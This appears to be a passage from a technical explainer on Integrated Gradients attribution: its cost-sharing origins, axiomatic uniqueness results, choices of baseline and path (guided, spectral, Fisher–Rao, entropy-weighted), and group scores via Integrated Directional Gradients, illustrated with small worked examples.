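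Suppose the departments of a company share a telephone system, and $F(x)$ is the cost of serving their demands $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, measured in minutes of calls. Under Aumann–Shapley pricing, each department pays a price per minute equal to the average marginal cost of its calls as all the demands grow from zero in proportion. Its bill, the price times its number of minutes, is given by the IG formula with a baseline of zero. The ordinary Shapley value treats each department as one player who arrives with all its calls at once, while Aumann–Shapley pricing in effect treats every tiny amount of calling as a separate player. When these tiny players arrive in random order, the fraction of calls that have arrived grows at nearly the same rate for every department, which produces the straight-line path used in IG.

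*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) gives a direct proof that, if costs never fall as demand grows and shares are never negative, every cost-sharing method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is a path method or an average of path methods. The paths are monotone, meaning that no demand decreases along them. Aumann–Shapley pricing uses the straight line from zero to the final demands. The Shapley value averages $n!$ paths, one for each order in which the demands can be raised one at a time from zero to their final values.

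### Where the uniqueness argument failed

Sundararajan and colleagues used two claims to single out IG among attribution methods. First, citing Friedman's theorem, they claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Second, they claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found counterexamples to both claims.

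The first step does not account for the fact that a network's output can fall when a feature increases, whereas a cost does not fall when demand rises. Attributions must therefore allow negative scores, which admits methods that cost sharing excludes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives an example for $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, in which the path runs from the baseline $(0, 0)$ through $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ to the input $(1, 0)$.

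| Stretch of the path | Added to $x_1$ | Added to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$ | +1 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 |

This method satisfies all four axioms in the first step. Yet every monotone path, and so any average of them, gives both inputs a score of 0 here, because $x_2$ stays at 0 throughout. The detour also breaks sensitivity. If the model is $x_1(1 - x_2)$ instead, the output rises from 0 to 1 and only $x_1$ ends at a different value, but the same path gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1.

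The paper repairs the first step with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this addition, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to $F$ a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's scores. Without the extra axiom, nobody knows whether every method that satisfies the original four is an average of path methods, even if non-monotone paths are allowed. Two later uniqueness claims, both from 2020, borrowed from cost sharing in the same way and needed the same repair.

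The problem with the second step is that symmetry applies only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They admit that it is artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without a justification for another path. But Friedman's paper contains a natural example, a method called serial cost. Its path raises all demands at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its final value. Equal demands stay equal throughout, so the method preserves symmetry. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, it gives scores of 0.5 and 1.5, while IG gives 1 and 1. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model and also proves that its method preserves symmetry.

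### Four ways to single out IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that IG is unique under several sets of assumptions. To repair the symmetry argument, they add affine scale invariance. For example, if a programmer adapts a model to take a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, the scores must stay the same. Serial cost fails this requirement. For the model $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, it gives scores of 0.5 and 1.5. If we measure $x_2$ in units twice as large, the model becomes $2 x_1 x_2$, the input becomes $(1, 1)$, and the scores change to 1 and 1.

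The new axiom, affine scale invariance, requires the path to keep the same shape for all inputs. An analyst can always rescale the features that changed so that they run from 0 to 1. Symmetry then requires all of them to rise together, and converting back to the original units gives the straight line. This result covers only methods that use a single monotone path. The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, and is excluded only because it does not use a single path.

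The other three characterizations do not assume a path. Each needs an assumption that the Shapley value violates.

| Assumptions that the Shapley value also satisfies | Extra assumption that leaves only IG |
|---|---|
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry, affine scale invariance | The method uses one monotone path |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Proportionality |
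| Linearity, completeness, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Continuity under Taylor approximation | A fixed rule for products of powers |

Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 0 to 64, and IG gives 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output by $1^3 = 1$, and adding it second raises it by $4^3 - 3^3 = 37$, so its Shapley value is the average, 19, which leaves 45 for $x_2$. If the features are dollars that two people put into the same fund, it seems fair to pay them in proportion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for investments than for machine learning.

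Symmetric monotonicity compares features' scores per unit of change from the baseline. If one feature's slope never exceeds another's anywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit must not exceed the other's either. In the same example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ has equal slopes for both features, so their scores per unit must be equal. IG meets this condition, giving 16 per unit to each, but the Shapley value gives 19 per unit to $x_1$ and 15 to $x_2$. For networks with ReLUs, the theorem also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that covers functions with bends.

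The last characterization starts from products such as $x_1^{100} x_2$, with a baseline of zero. At $(2, 2)$ the output is $2^{101}$. IG divides it in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101 and $x_2$ gets 1/101, while the Shapley value gives them half each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output, which is a reasonable argument for equal shares. IG is the only method that follows the exponent rule and whose scores for polynomial approximations of a smooth function approach its scores for the function itself. This theorem covers only smooth functions, but a companion result connects it to ReLU networks. As smooth curves approximate the ReLUs more closely, the IG scores approach those of the original network, provided the straight line from the baseline to the input does not run along a bend in the network's function.

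Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attributing one hidden layer to another, proposes a different extra axiom. If we rotate a layer's coordinates so that one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should get the whole score. The post sketches a proof that only the straight-line path satisfies this axiom. The proof relies on Friedman's theorem without the positivity condition, so it needs the same repair. The motivation for the axiom is also specific to hidden layers, whose axes are often arbitrary. It has little relevance to inputs such as income and age, which have distinct meanings.

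### IG against the Shapley value

IG and the Shapley value both satisfy all six original axioms. They always give the same scores when the model is a sum of functions of single features and products of two features, such as $x_1 x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the minimum function to show how they can differ.

Suppose a workshop builds bicycles from frames and pairs of wheels, so its output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$. It has 1 frame and 3 pairs of wheels, and the baseline is an empty workshop. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, there are fewer frames than pairs of wheels, so the output rises only with the frames. IG therefore gives the frames 1 and the wheels 0. The Shapley value averages each part's contribution over the two orders in which the parts can be added. In either order, the first part leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so both score 1/2.

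Both answers describe the function correctly. The IG scores show which part is in short supply, since another frame would allow a second bicycle while another pair of wheels would add nothing. The Shapley scores reflect that no bicycle can be built without both. Someone who took the IG score of 0 to mean that the wheels could be removed would lose the only bicycle. Someone deciding what to order couldn't tell from two equal Shapley scores which part was needed.

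Small changes in the inputs also affect the two methods differently. With 1 frame and 1.01 pairs of wheels, IG gives all the credit to the frames, and with 1.01 frames and 1 pair it gives all the credit to the wheels. The Shapley value stays at 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either method's result on this function, and their stronger argument for IG is that it takes less computation. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, evaluating a single order of adding the pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than IG usually needs. They also suspect that pictures made partly of the input and partly of the baseline could produce artefacts because they are unlike anything in the network's training data, although the dimmed photographs on IG's path are unusual too.

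The choice between the Shapley value and IG depends on what the scores are for. The Shapley value is better suited to measuring the effect of removing whole parts, such as documents from a prompt. IG is more natural for quantities that can grow gradually, and it may be the only computationally feasible option when there are many thousands of features.

### What the axioms leave open

The three-word example shows how little the axioms can settle about the meaning of a score. Let $n$, $v$ and $g$ stand for "not", "very" and "good", with 0 for absent and 1 for present. The following polynomial gives all eight outputs in the table:

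$$F = -n + 2g + vg - 3ng - 2nvg$$

The polynomial also has values for partly present words, so IG can use it. Each word appears with an exponent of at most 1, so IG divides every product equally among its words. Its scores therefore equal the Shapley values, and both methods satisfy all six axioms. Yet the +0.33 for "good" combines positive and negative effects without showing them separately. The axioms ensure that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, but a reader who wants to know what "good" does in this phrase needs the interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions or the logic that a network uses.

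The axioms also allow any baseline. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ has IG scores of 1/2 and 1/2 from the baseline $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 from the baseline $(1, 0)$. Both pairs have the correct sum, but they describe changes from different starting points. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Scoring phrases and image regions requires further axioms. For some questions about a model's behaviour, methods that are complete and linear can provably do no better than guessing.

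Some researchers would drop completeness itself. In the discussion below Apollo Research's post, one commenter doubted that any sensible method can satisfy it and saw no need for it. Someone defending the post replied that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions, but was not very confident of this. Whether completeness is needed depends on the use. When an insurer has to explain how a customer's credit record produced a premium, the parts should add up to the amount on the bill. A developer who only wants to find the word that misled a classifier doesn't need a correct total, and may learn more from deleting words and watching the output.

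## Choosing the baseline and the path

Users of IG must pick a baseline and can also replace the straight line with another path. Both choices change the scores, as one can check by hand for the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$.

| Baseline | Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | Straight line | 1.5 | 0.5 |
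| $(0, 0)$ | $x_1$ changes first | 0 | 2 |
| $(0, 0)$ | $x_2$ changes first | 2 | 0 |

The output is 0 at both baselines and 2 at the input, so the scores in every row add up to 2, as they should. From $(0, 1)$, $x_2$ starts halfway to its final value, so it is larger while $x_1$ increases, and $x_1$ gets a higher score. When the features change one at a time, the one that changes last gets all the credit.

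Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. The check is useful, but $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both pass it here, so it can't determine which to use.

### What each baseline treats as absent

Sarpong and Commey list most of the baselines below as common choices, along with some for particular fields, such as a paraphrase of a sentence.

| Baseline | What counts as absent | Main drawback |
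|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | Brightness | Black pixels always score 0 |
| Mean of the data | Any departure from the average | The average may be impossible, such as a household with 1.7 cars |
| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail | Smooth areas score close to 0 |
| Random noise | Recognisable structure | Scores change with the random draw |
| Samples from the data | Whatever sets this input apart from typical ones | Needs many runs, and averaging can hide disagreement |
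| A contrasting example | Whatever sets this input apart from that one | Features that the two share score 0 |

With a black baseline, IG assigns 0 to every black pixel, however strongly the network responds to it, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. In a photograph of a black cat on snow, the snow therefore receives nearly all the attribution for "cat". With a white baseline, the snow scores 0 instead.

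Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, nevertheless argue for an all-zero input as the baseline. They think people and models read pixel values relative to 0, just as we measure a car's speed relative to the ground without having to say so. But they also show that a black image is not neutral for the model. The object detector DETR still draws boxes and assigns class scores for a black image, so the attribution scores explain a change from those boxes, not from an empty result.

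### The constant-shift experiment

Whether zero is the natural baseline for pixels depends on their encoding. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by training a network on handwritten digits, white strokes on a black background, with 0 for black and 1 for white. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. The first layer multiplies the pixels by weights and adds a constant. Adjusting that constant cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks give the same output for every digit.

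IG with a baseline of zeros still gave different heatmaps for the original and shifted networks, even though both produce the same outputs. For example, suppose a network multiplies two pixels, one white with value 1 and one grey with value 0.5. From a baseline of zeros, its output rises from 0 to 0.5, and each pixel scores 0.25. The shifted network receives the same pixels with 1 subtracted from each, so its inputs are 0 and −0.5, and it computes $(u_1 + 1)(u_2 + 1)$. From a baseline of zeros, its output falls from 1 to 0.5. The white pixel is already at its baseline value, so it scores 0 and the grey pixel scores −0.5. In the digit images, the white strokes therefore score 0 in the shifted network, and the background receives all the attribution.

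Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because the two networks take different inputs. Affine scale invariance covers changes of units only if the analyst converts the baseline along with the input. If the baseline is a black image in both encodings, 0 in one and −1 in the other, the scores agree. The experiment is therefore evidence against using zero as the default baseline, but not against IG itself.

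Many image pipelines subtract the average colour of the training photographs before passing a picture to the network. After this subtraction, an array of zeros represents a uniform image in the average colour, and black has negative values. An analyst who keeps the software's default baseline of zeros may therefore believe it is black when it is closer to grey.

### Baselines for text

In a language model, a baseline of zeros means an all-zero embedding for every token. Normally, none of the embeddings the model learned for its vocabulary is all zeros, so this baseline is unlike any input in training, and the model's output for it is not guaranteed to be neutral.

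A special token is sometimes a better baseline. Models like BERT train on sentences in which a mask token hides some of the words, so the mask's embedding has a learned meaning, roughly "some word belongs here". Padding tokens, which bring short texts up to a common length, are less suitable because models usually skip them, so a padding token that the model has to process is also unfamiliar. Even with a well-chosen token, the mixtures of embeddings along the line don't correspond to real text.

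### Samples from the data and contrasting examples

Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the single baseline with a collection $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The software estimates this by averaging over many random draws of $x'$ and $\alpha$. The average approaches the result of running IG from every baseline in $D$ and averaging the scores. Completeness now means that the scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$.

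Averaging the scores is different from averaging the baselines. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, suppose $D$ contains $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$.

| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(2, 2)$ | −2 | 0 |
| Expected gradients over both | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Their mean, $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 1 |

The −0.5 for $x_1$ is the average of +1 and −2. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that $x_1$ raised the output relative to one case and lowered it relative to the other, so the individual scores are worth keeping.

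The collection does not have to be the whole training set. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites work in particle physics that averaged over background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists want to tell apart from a rare signal. Averaging this way gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros, which corresponds to no physical event.

Using a contrasting example as the baseline narrows the comparison to one case. In the three-word example, the usual baseline masks every word, and "not", "very" and "good" score −3.17, −0.17 and +0.33. If the baseline is "very good", with only "not" masked, the output falls from +3 to −3. Only "not" changes, so it scores −6 and the other words score 0. The fully masked baseline suits the question of why the phrase is negative rather than neutral, and the "very good" baseline suits the question of why it is negative when "very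 good" alone is positive.

### How the straight line gathers noise

With a black baseline, many of the slopes that IG averages come from very dark copies of the photograph. Training shapes the network's behaviour on normal photographs but does little to control its slopes on dark ones.

Suppose a model adds two pixels, so both slopes are 1 on normal photographs, and both pixels rise from 0 to 1. Between 10% and 20% brightness, however, the slopes are 21 and −19. These sum to 2, so the output still rises at the usual rate and would not reveal the change. But the average slopes, which are the IG scores, are now 3 and −1. They still add up to 2, as they should, and more integration steps would not change them because they are already exact. They describe the model correctly over the whole line, but they would mislead a reader who wants to know about the photograph.

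*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the straight line brings in fine texture at the same rate as large shapes. Image networks react strongly to fine patterns, so erratic slopes enter the total before the picture contains a recognisable object. Martino and Tschiatschek traced a single photograph and found that the prediction changed mostly near the black end of the line. Many of the remaining steps added slopes to the total while the prediction barely changed.

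### Guided IG

Guided IG, the 2021 method that adapts its path to the model, is designed to avoid erratic slopes. At each step it computes the slope for every feature and moves only the features with the smallest absolute slopes towards their final values. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it moved 10% of the features at a time. Features with large slopes move later, when more of the image is in place.

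From the baseline $(0, 1)$, the slopes of $x_1 x_2$ are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Guided IG moves $x_2$ first, from 1 to 2, which adds nothing because $x_1$ is still 0. It then moves $x_1$ from 0 to 1 at a slope of 2. The scores are 2 and 0, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 for IG. This function has no noise to remove, so the method only took credit away from $x_2$, a feature that matters only in combination with $x_1$. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) similarly object in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that steering away from large slopes discards useful signal along with the noise.

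### The spectral path

Kim and colleagues' path adds the large shapes of a picture before the fine detail. For each colour channel, the difference between the image and the baseline is a grid of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits this grid into a sum of simple patterns, each formed by multiplying one column of values by one row. Each pattern $i$ has a strength $\sigma_i$, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. In natural photographs, the strong patterns mostly carry large shapes, and the weak ones carry texture and noise.

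Pattern $i$ starts to appear at the point $s_i$ of the path and is complete at $e_i$:

$$s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right), \qquad e_i = s_i + \omega$$

The setting $\omega$ controls how much the patterns' growth overlaps. At the recommended value of 0.4, the strongest pattern grows between 0 and 0.4 of the way along the path, a pattern half as strong grows between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest grows between about 0.6 and 1. At $\omega = 1$, all the patterns grow together, which is ordinary IG.

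The strongest k patterns reproduce the difference more closely than any other sum of k patterns. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this justifies the order of the path but does not make the scores faithful.

As a side effect, the path can also take pixels past their final values. Suppose a picture of 2 by 2 pixels has three white pixels (1) and a black one (0) at the bottom right, and the baseline is black. The stronger pattern takes the top-left pixel to 1.17, its two neighbours to 0.72 and the black pixel to 0.45. The weaker pattern then brings all four to their final values.

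| Model | IG scores | Spectral scores |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left × top-right | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.28 and 0.72 |
| Top-left × bottom-right (black) | 0 and 0 | +0.22 and −0.22 |

The two top pixels have equal values and interchangeable roles but get different scores, which violates the symmetry axiom. But Kim and colleagues prove a weaker form of symmetry. If rotating or mirroring the whole picture never changes the model's output, the heatmap rotates or mirrors with the picture. In the table's second row, the black pixel gets a score because the path brightened it and then darkened it again. Its score is negative although the product never falls as pixels brighten, which violates non-decreasing positivity.

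### The Fisher–Rao path

Cui and Fan considered defining absence by choosing the output the model should give and then finding an image that produces it, but they judged this almost impossible. Martino and Tschiatschek attempt it for classifiers, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target output. Their path is named after the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

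1. Take the square root of each class probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Mark equally spaced waypoints on the shortest arc from the current prediction to the uniform one. With two classes, the halfway point between 100%/0% and 50%/50% is about 85%/15%.
3. Start from the photograph and alter its pixels slightly so that the prediction moves towards the next waypoint. Limit how far the prediction and the pixels can move in one step, and favour smooth changes over speckled ones.
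4. Add up the slopes of the explained class's logit along the resulting sequence of images, and reverse the sign so that the scores run from the final image to the photograph.

The smoothing in step 3 is important. When Martino and Tschiatschek left it out in one example, the images still looked close to the original while the prediction changed, and the heatmap was speckled.

The search often stops short of its target. Without the limit on pixel changes, the final prediction for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, was on average about as uncertain as an even choice among 90 classes, while the target was an even choice among 1,000. Adding the limit usually left the prediction further from the target. Completeness therefore applies to the image that the search reaches. Even measured from that image, the average gap between the scores' total and the change in output was 1% for ResNet-18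 but 42% for ResNet-50. Users of IG usually accept a gap of a few per cent.

The method took 4.7 to 22.3 times as long as IG with 300 steps. On the largest network, it took 319 seconds per image, compared with 15 for IG. It also replaces the choice of a baseline image with six numerical settings, which Martino and Tschiatschek tuned separately for each network. An analyst who wants a particular contrast can choose a different target prediction, such as a tie between two classes.

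### Weighting the gradients instead

Myana and colleagues keep the straight line and change how each step's contribution is divided. Suppose the output changes by $\delta F$ over one step, and $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$ at that step. Feature $i$ gets the share $w_i\, \delta F$, with

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They have the highest entropy, meaning they are as even as possible, for a given emphasis on features with steep slopes. A small temperature $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the steepest features, and a large one spreads it evenly. Myana and colleagues recommend $\tau = 3$.

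Completeness holds for any number of steps, even one, because the inputs' attributions at each step add up to that step's change in output. Checking the sum of the attributions therefore no longer detects numerical error.

The other consequences are more serious. The weighted method can credit a feature that the model ignores, which breaks the dummy axiom. If a model with two inputs returns $x_1$, and $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, the slopes are 1 and 0, so with $\tau = 3$ the scores are 0.58 and 0.42. The method can also give a positive score to a feature that lowered the output. For $3x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives 3 and −1, while the weighted method gives 1.87 and 0.13. An appendix to the paper discusses a signed version.

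As $\tau$ grows, the map approaches one in which every pixel has the same score. Such a map would be very stable under small changes to the input but would explain nothing, so the large stability gains the paper reports are weak evidence for the method.

### Which axioms survive

| Method | Still satisfies | No longer guarantees | Computation compared with IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Completeness, sensitivity, dummy, symmetry | Linearity | More, because each step depends on the one before |
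| Spectral path | Completeness, sensitivity, dummy, linearity | Symmetry, non-decreasing positivity | 16% more time |
| Fisher–Rao path | Dummy, and completeness relative to the image reached | Sensitivity, linearity, symmetry | 4.7 to 22.3 times as much time |
| Entropy-regularized weights | Completeness, symmetry | Sensitivity, dummy, linearity | Up to about 25% more time per step |

Linearity fails whenever the path or the weights depend on the model's slopes, because an average of two networks then has its own path or weights. The spectral path avoids this because it depends only on the image and the baseline. All four methods keep implementation invariance, although for the Fisher–Rao path, two networks must agree on every class, not just the one being explained, to be guaranteed the same attributions.

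### Whether the path matters more than the baseline

Kim and colleagues tested three paths from three baselines on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using the classifier ResNet18. To calculate their measure, DiffID, they added pixels in order of their attribution scores and recorded the model's confidence, did the same while removing pixels, and subtracted the second result from the first. A higher DiffID is better.

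| Path | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing IG's baseline from black to a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled its score, a gain of 0.147. With the black baseline kept, switching from IG to guided IG gained 0.098, and switching to the spectral path gained 0.189. With the blurred baseline, the spectral path scored only 0.010 higher than IG, and guided IG scored lower than IG. The small spread in the spectral path's row supports Kim and colleagues' conclusion that their path is robust to the choice of baseline. But the table also suggests that much of the path's advantage comes from repairing the effects of a black baseline. A blurred copy already contains the large shapes, so a coarse-to-fine path has less to improve.

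DiffID needs a way to fill in missing pixels, so the test itself uses a baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that this explains why Blur IG, which integrates from a blurred image to a sharp one, beat their method on tests that removed pixels by blurring them.

These papers also include tests of their own methods, and the results do not always hold across settings, data and measures. The spectral path had the best DiffID in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, but raising $\omega$ from 0.4 to 0.6 cut its score on pet photographs from 0.521 to 0.363. In a small test on text, it performed nearly as well as IG only when $\omega$ was large, where the two methods are nearly the same. The Fisher–Rao path had the best average on five of six networks for one measure that accounts for the size of the attribution scores. Myana and colleagues' weighting led by an average of only 0.44%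 on ranking tests, but by about 28% on overlap with object outlines.

Results for guided IG conflict. In deletion tests on ImageNet photographs, it beat IG on all three networks that Kim and colleagues tested, but did worse than IG on all six that Myana and colleagues tested. The two teams used different networks and different versions of the test, so the results may both be right. None of the three 2026 papers compares its method with those of the other two.

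The best baseline also varies between models. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines with their weighting on two networks. On tests of ranking, plain colours gave similar results to black, within 0.7% of the group's average for the transformer EVA-02 and within 4% for ResNet101. But Gaussian noise cut the overlap with object outlines by three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly changed it on ResNet101.

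### A procedure for choosing a baseline

1. State the comparison in words before computing anything, for example "Why did the model refuse this applicant when it accepted that one?" If the question names another case, use that case as the baseline. If it concerns what is unusual about the input, use samples from the data.
2. Build the baseline in the form that the network receives. For an image, find out which number stands for black after preprocessing. For text, prefer a token with a trained meaning to an all-zero embedding.
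3. Run the model on the baseline. Record the output being explained and the class that the model prefers there. If the explained class already has a probability of 0.6, the scores won't explain how the model got that far.
4. List the features whose values match the baseline. On the straight line they score 0 whatever the model does with them. If the question is about one of them, choose another baseline.
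5. Start with the straight line. If the heatmap is too noisy to use, try a different baseline before a different path, since it requires no new method and, in Kim and colleagues' test, gave most of the improvement. If another path still seems necessary, show the straight-line scores beside it.
6. Compute the scores from at least one other baseline that fits the same question, and compare signs, order and sizes. With samples from the data, report how many were used and how widely the scores varied. Don't choose the baseline whose heatmap looks most sensible, because that selects for plausibility.
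7. Publish the baseline, the preprocessing, the outputs at the baseline and the input, the path and its settings, and the range of each score. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 2)$, the straight line gives $x_1$ between 1 and 1.5 and $x_2$ between 0.5 and 1 over the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Those ranges support the claim that both features raised the output, but not the claim that $x_1$ mattered more.

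## Scoring groups that are fixed in advance

In the three-word example, "very good" can have at least four different scores, which differ even on whether the phrase raised or lowered the output.

| How to score "very good" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Show it alone | 3 − 0 | +3 |
| Remove it from the full phrase | −3 − (−1) | −2 |
| Add its words' Shapley values | −1/6 + 1/3 | +0.17 |
| Treat it as one player against "not" | Average of +3 and −2 | +0.5 |

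The +3 measures the model's response to the phrase by itself, which is useful for checking whether the model has learned that "very" strengthens "good". The −2 comes from deleting the phrase, which raises the output from −3 to −1.

The other two scores are averages over the orders in which the words can be added. When all three words are added separately, "not" comes between "very" and "good" in two of the six orders. In those two orders the pair contributes −2 and +1, which pulls its average down to +0.17. If "very good" is always added as a whole, only two orders remain. The phrase contributes +3 when added before "not" and −2 when added after it, so it scores +0.5 and "not" scores −3.5. These two scores are the right ones for dividing the total of −3 between the two units, while +0.17 is the right subtotal for a reader who already has a list of word scores.

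Shapley values can score the groups in any division of the features into groups that don't overlap. The analyst computes them as usual, but treats each group as a single player whose features are either all present or all absent. With ten image regions, this takes 1,024 runs of the model, however many pixels the regions contain.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to scores from game theory, that scores from different divisions are not comparable, because changing the division changes the game. They also warn that a group can score highly either because its members produce a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. The score of +0.5 for "very good" does not separate these causes, so we also need the interaction of +1 between its words.

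### Integrated Directional Gradients

IG scores single features. *Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) extends it to groups of features, which the analyst supplies as a hierarchy. For text, the hierarchy comes from a constituency parse tree, which groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, by grammar. In "Frenetic but not really funny", "really" first joins "funny", and then "not" joins "really funny". The tree also divides words into tokens, and each token into the single dimensions of its embedding.

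1. For each group $S$, find the slope of the output when all its members move together towards their final values and everything else stays still. Let $z_S$ be the list of differences $x_i - x'_i$ for the members of $S$, with 0 for all other features, and let $\lVert z_S \rVert$ be its length. The slope in this direction is $\nabla F \cdot z_S / \lVert z_S \rVert$.
2. Average this slope over the straight line from the baseline to the input:

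$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) \cdot \frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S \rVert}\, d\alpha$$

3. Drop the signs and divide by the total over all groups in the tree. The result is the group's dividend, $d(S)$, and all the dividends add up to 1.
4. Give each group a value $V(S)$, the sum of its own dividend and the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. The sign of $\mathrm{IDG}(S)$ sets the colour on the heatmap.

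The term "dividend" comes from the economist John Harsanyi, for whom a group's dividend is whatever it produces beyond the dividends of its subgroups. In the three-word example, that is +1 for "very good". Sikdar and colleagues intend their dividend to measure interaction too, but the formula does something else. Since the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals,

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{\lVert z_S \rVert}$$

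A group's IDG therefore depends only on its members' ordinary IG scores and the distances they moved. For example, the features in $F = x_1 + x_2$ do not interact. At $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, IDG is 1 for each feature and $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the pair, so 41% of the three scores' total goes to a joint effect that does not exist.

Using the polynomial from the section on axioms, the three-word example gives the following results.

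| Group | Sum of IG scores | IDG | Dividend | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −3.17 | −3.17 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| very | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| good | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| very good | +0.17 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| not very good | −3 | −1.73 | 0.31 | 1 |

The signs make sense because "very good" is positive and the full phrase is negative. But the value of "very good" is small because its words' IG scores are small, and nothing in the table corresponds to the +3 that "very good" produces by itself.

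### Axioms for groups

Sikdar and colleagues designed the method around eight axioms. Four of them concern the values of groups in a cooperative game:

- No group has a negative value.
- The empty group has a value of 0.
- A group is worth at least as much as any of its subsets.
- Two groups without common members are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values.

The other four adapt the single-feature axioms of sensitivity, dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance. Any group containing a feature that changes the output must have a positive value, and a feature that the model ignores must add nothing to any group. Symmetry applies to two features only if they also occupy equivalent positions in the tree.

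The method does not satisfy linearity because it rescales every explanation to a total of 1. It satisfies completeness only in the sense that the whole input always has a value of 1, however confident the prediction was.

The method does not satisfy the axiom about ignored features. For $F = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the dividends are 0.59 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.41 for the pair. Adding $x_2$, which the model ignores, to the group $\{x_1\}$ raises the group's value from 0.59 to 1. The published proof does not account for the change in the length of $z_S$ when a member is added, or for the larger group's own dividend, which is included in its value.

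The axioms about group values also deserve some doubt, because words often work against each other. Sikdar and colleagues argue that importance has no direction and that cooperation can only help. Under these axioms, a phrase can never be worth less than its parts, so only the colour can show when "not" cancels "good".

### What the experiments showed

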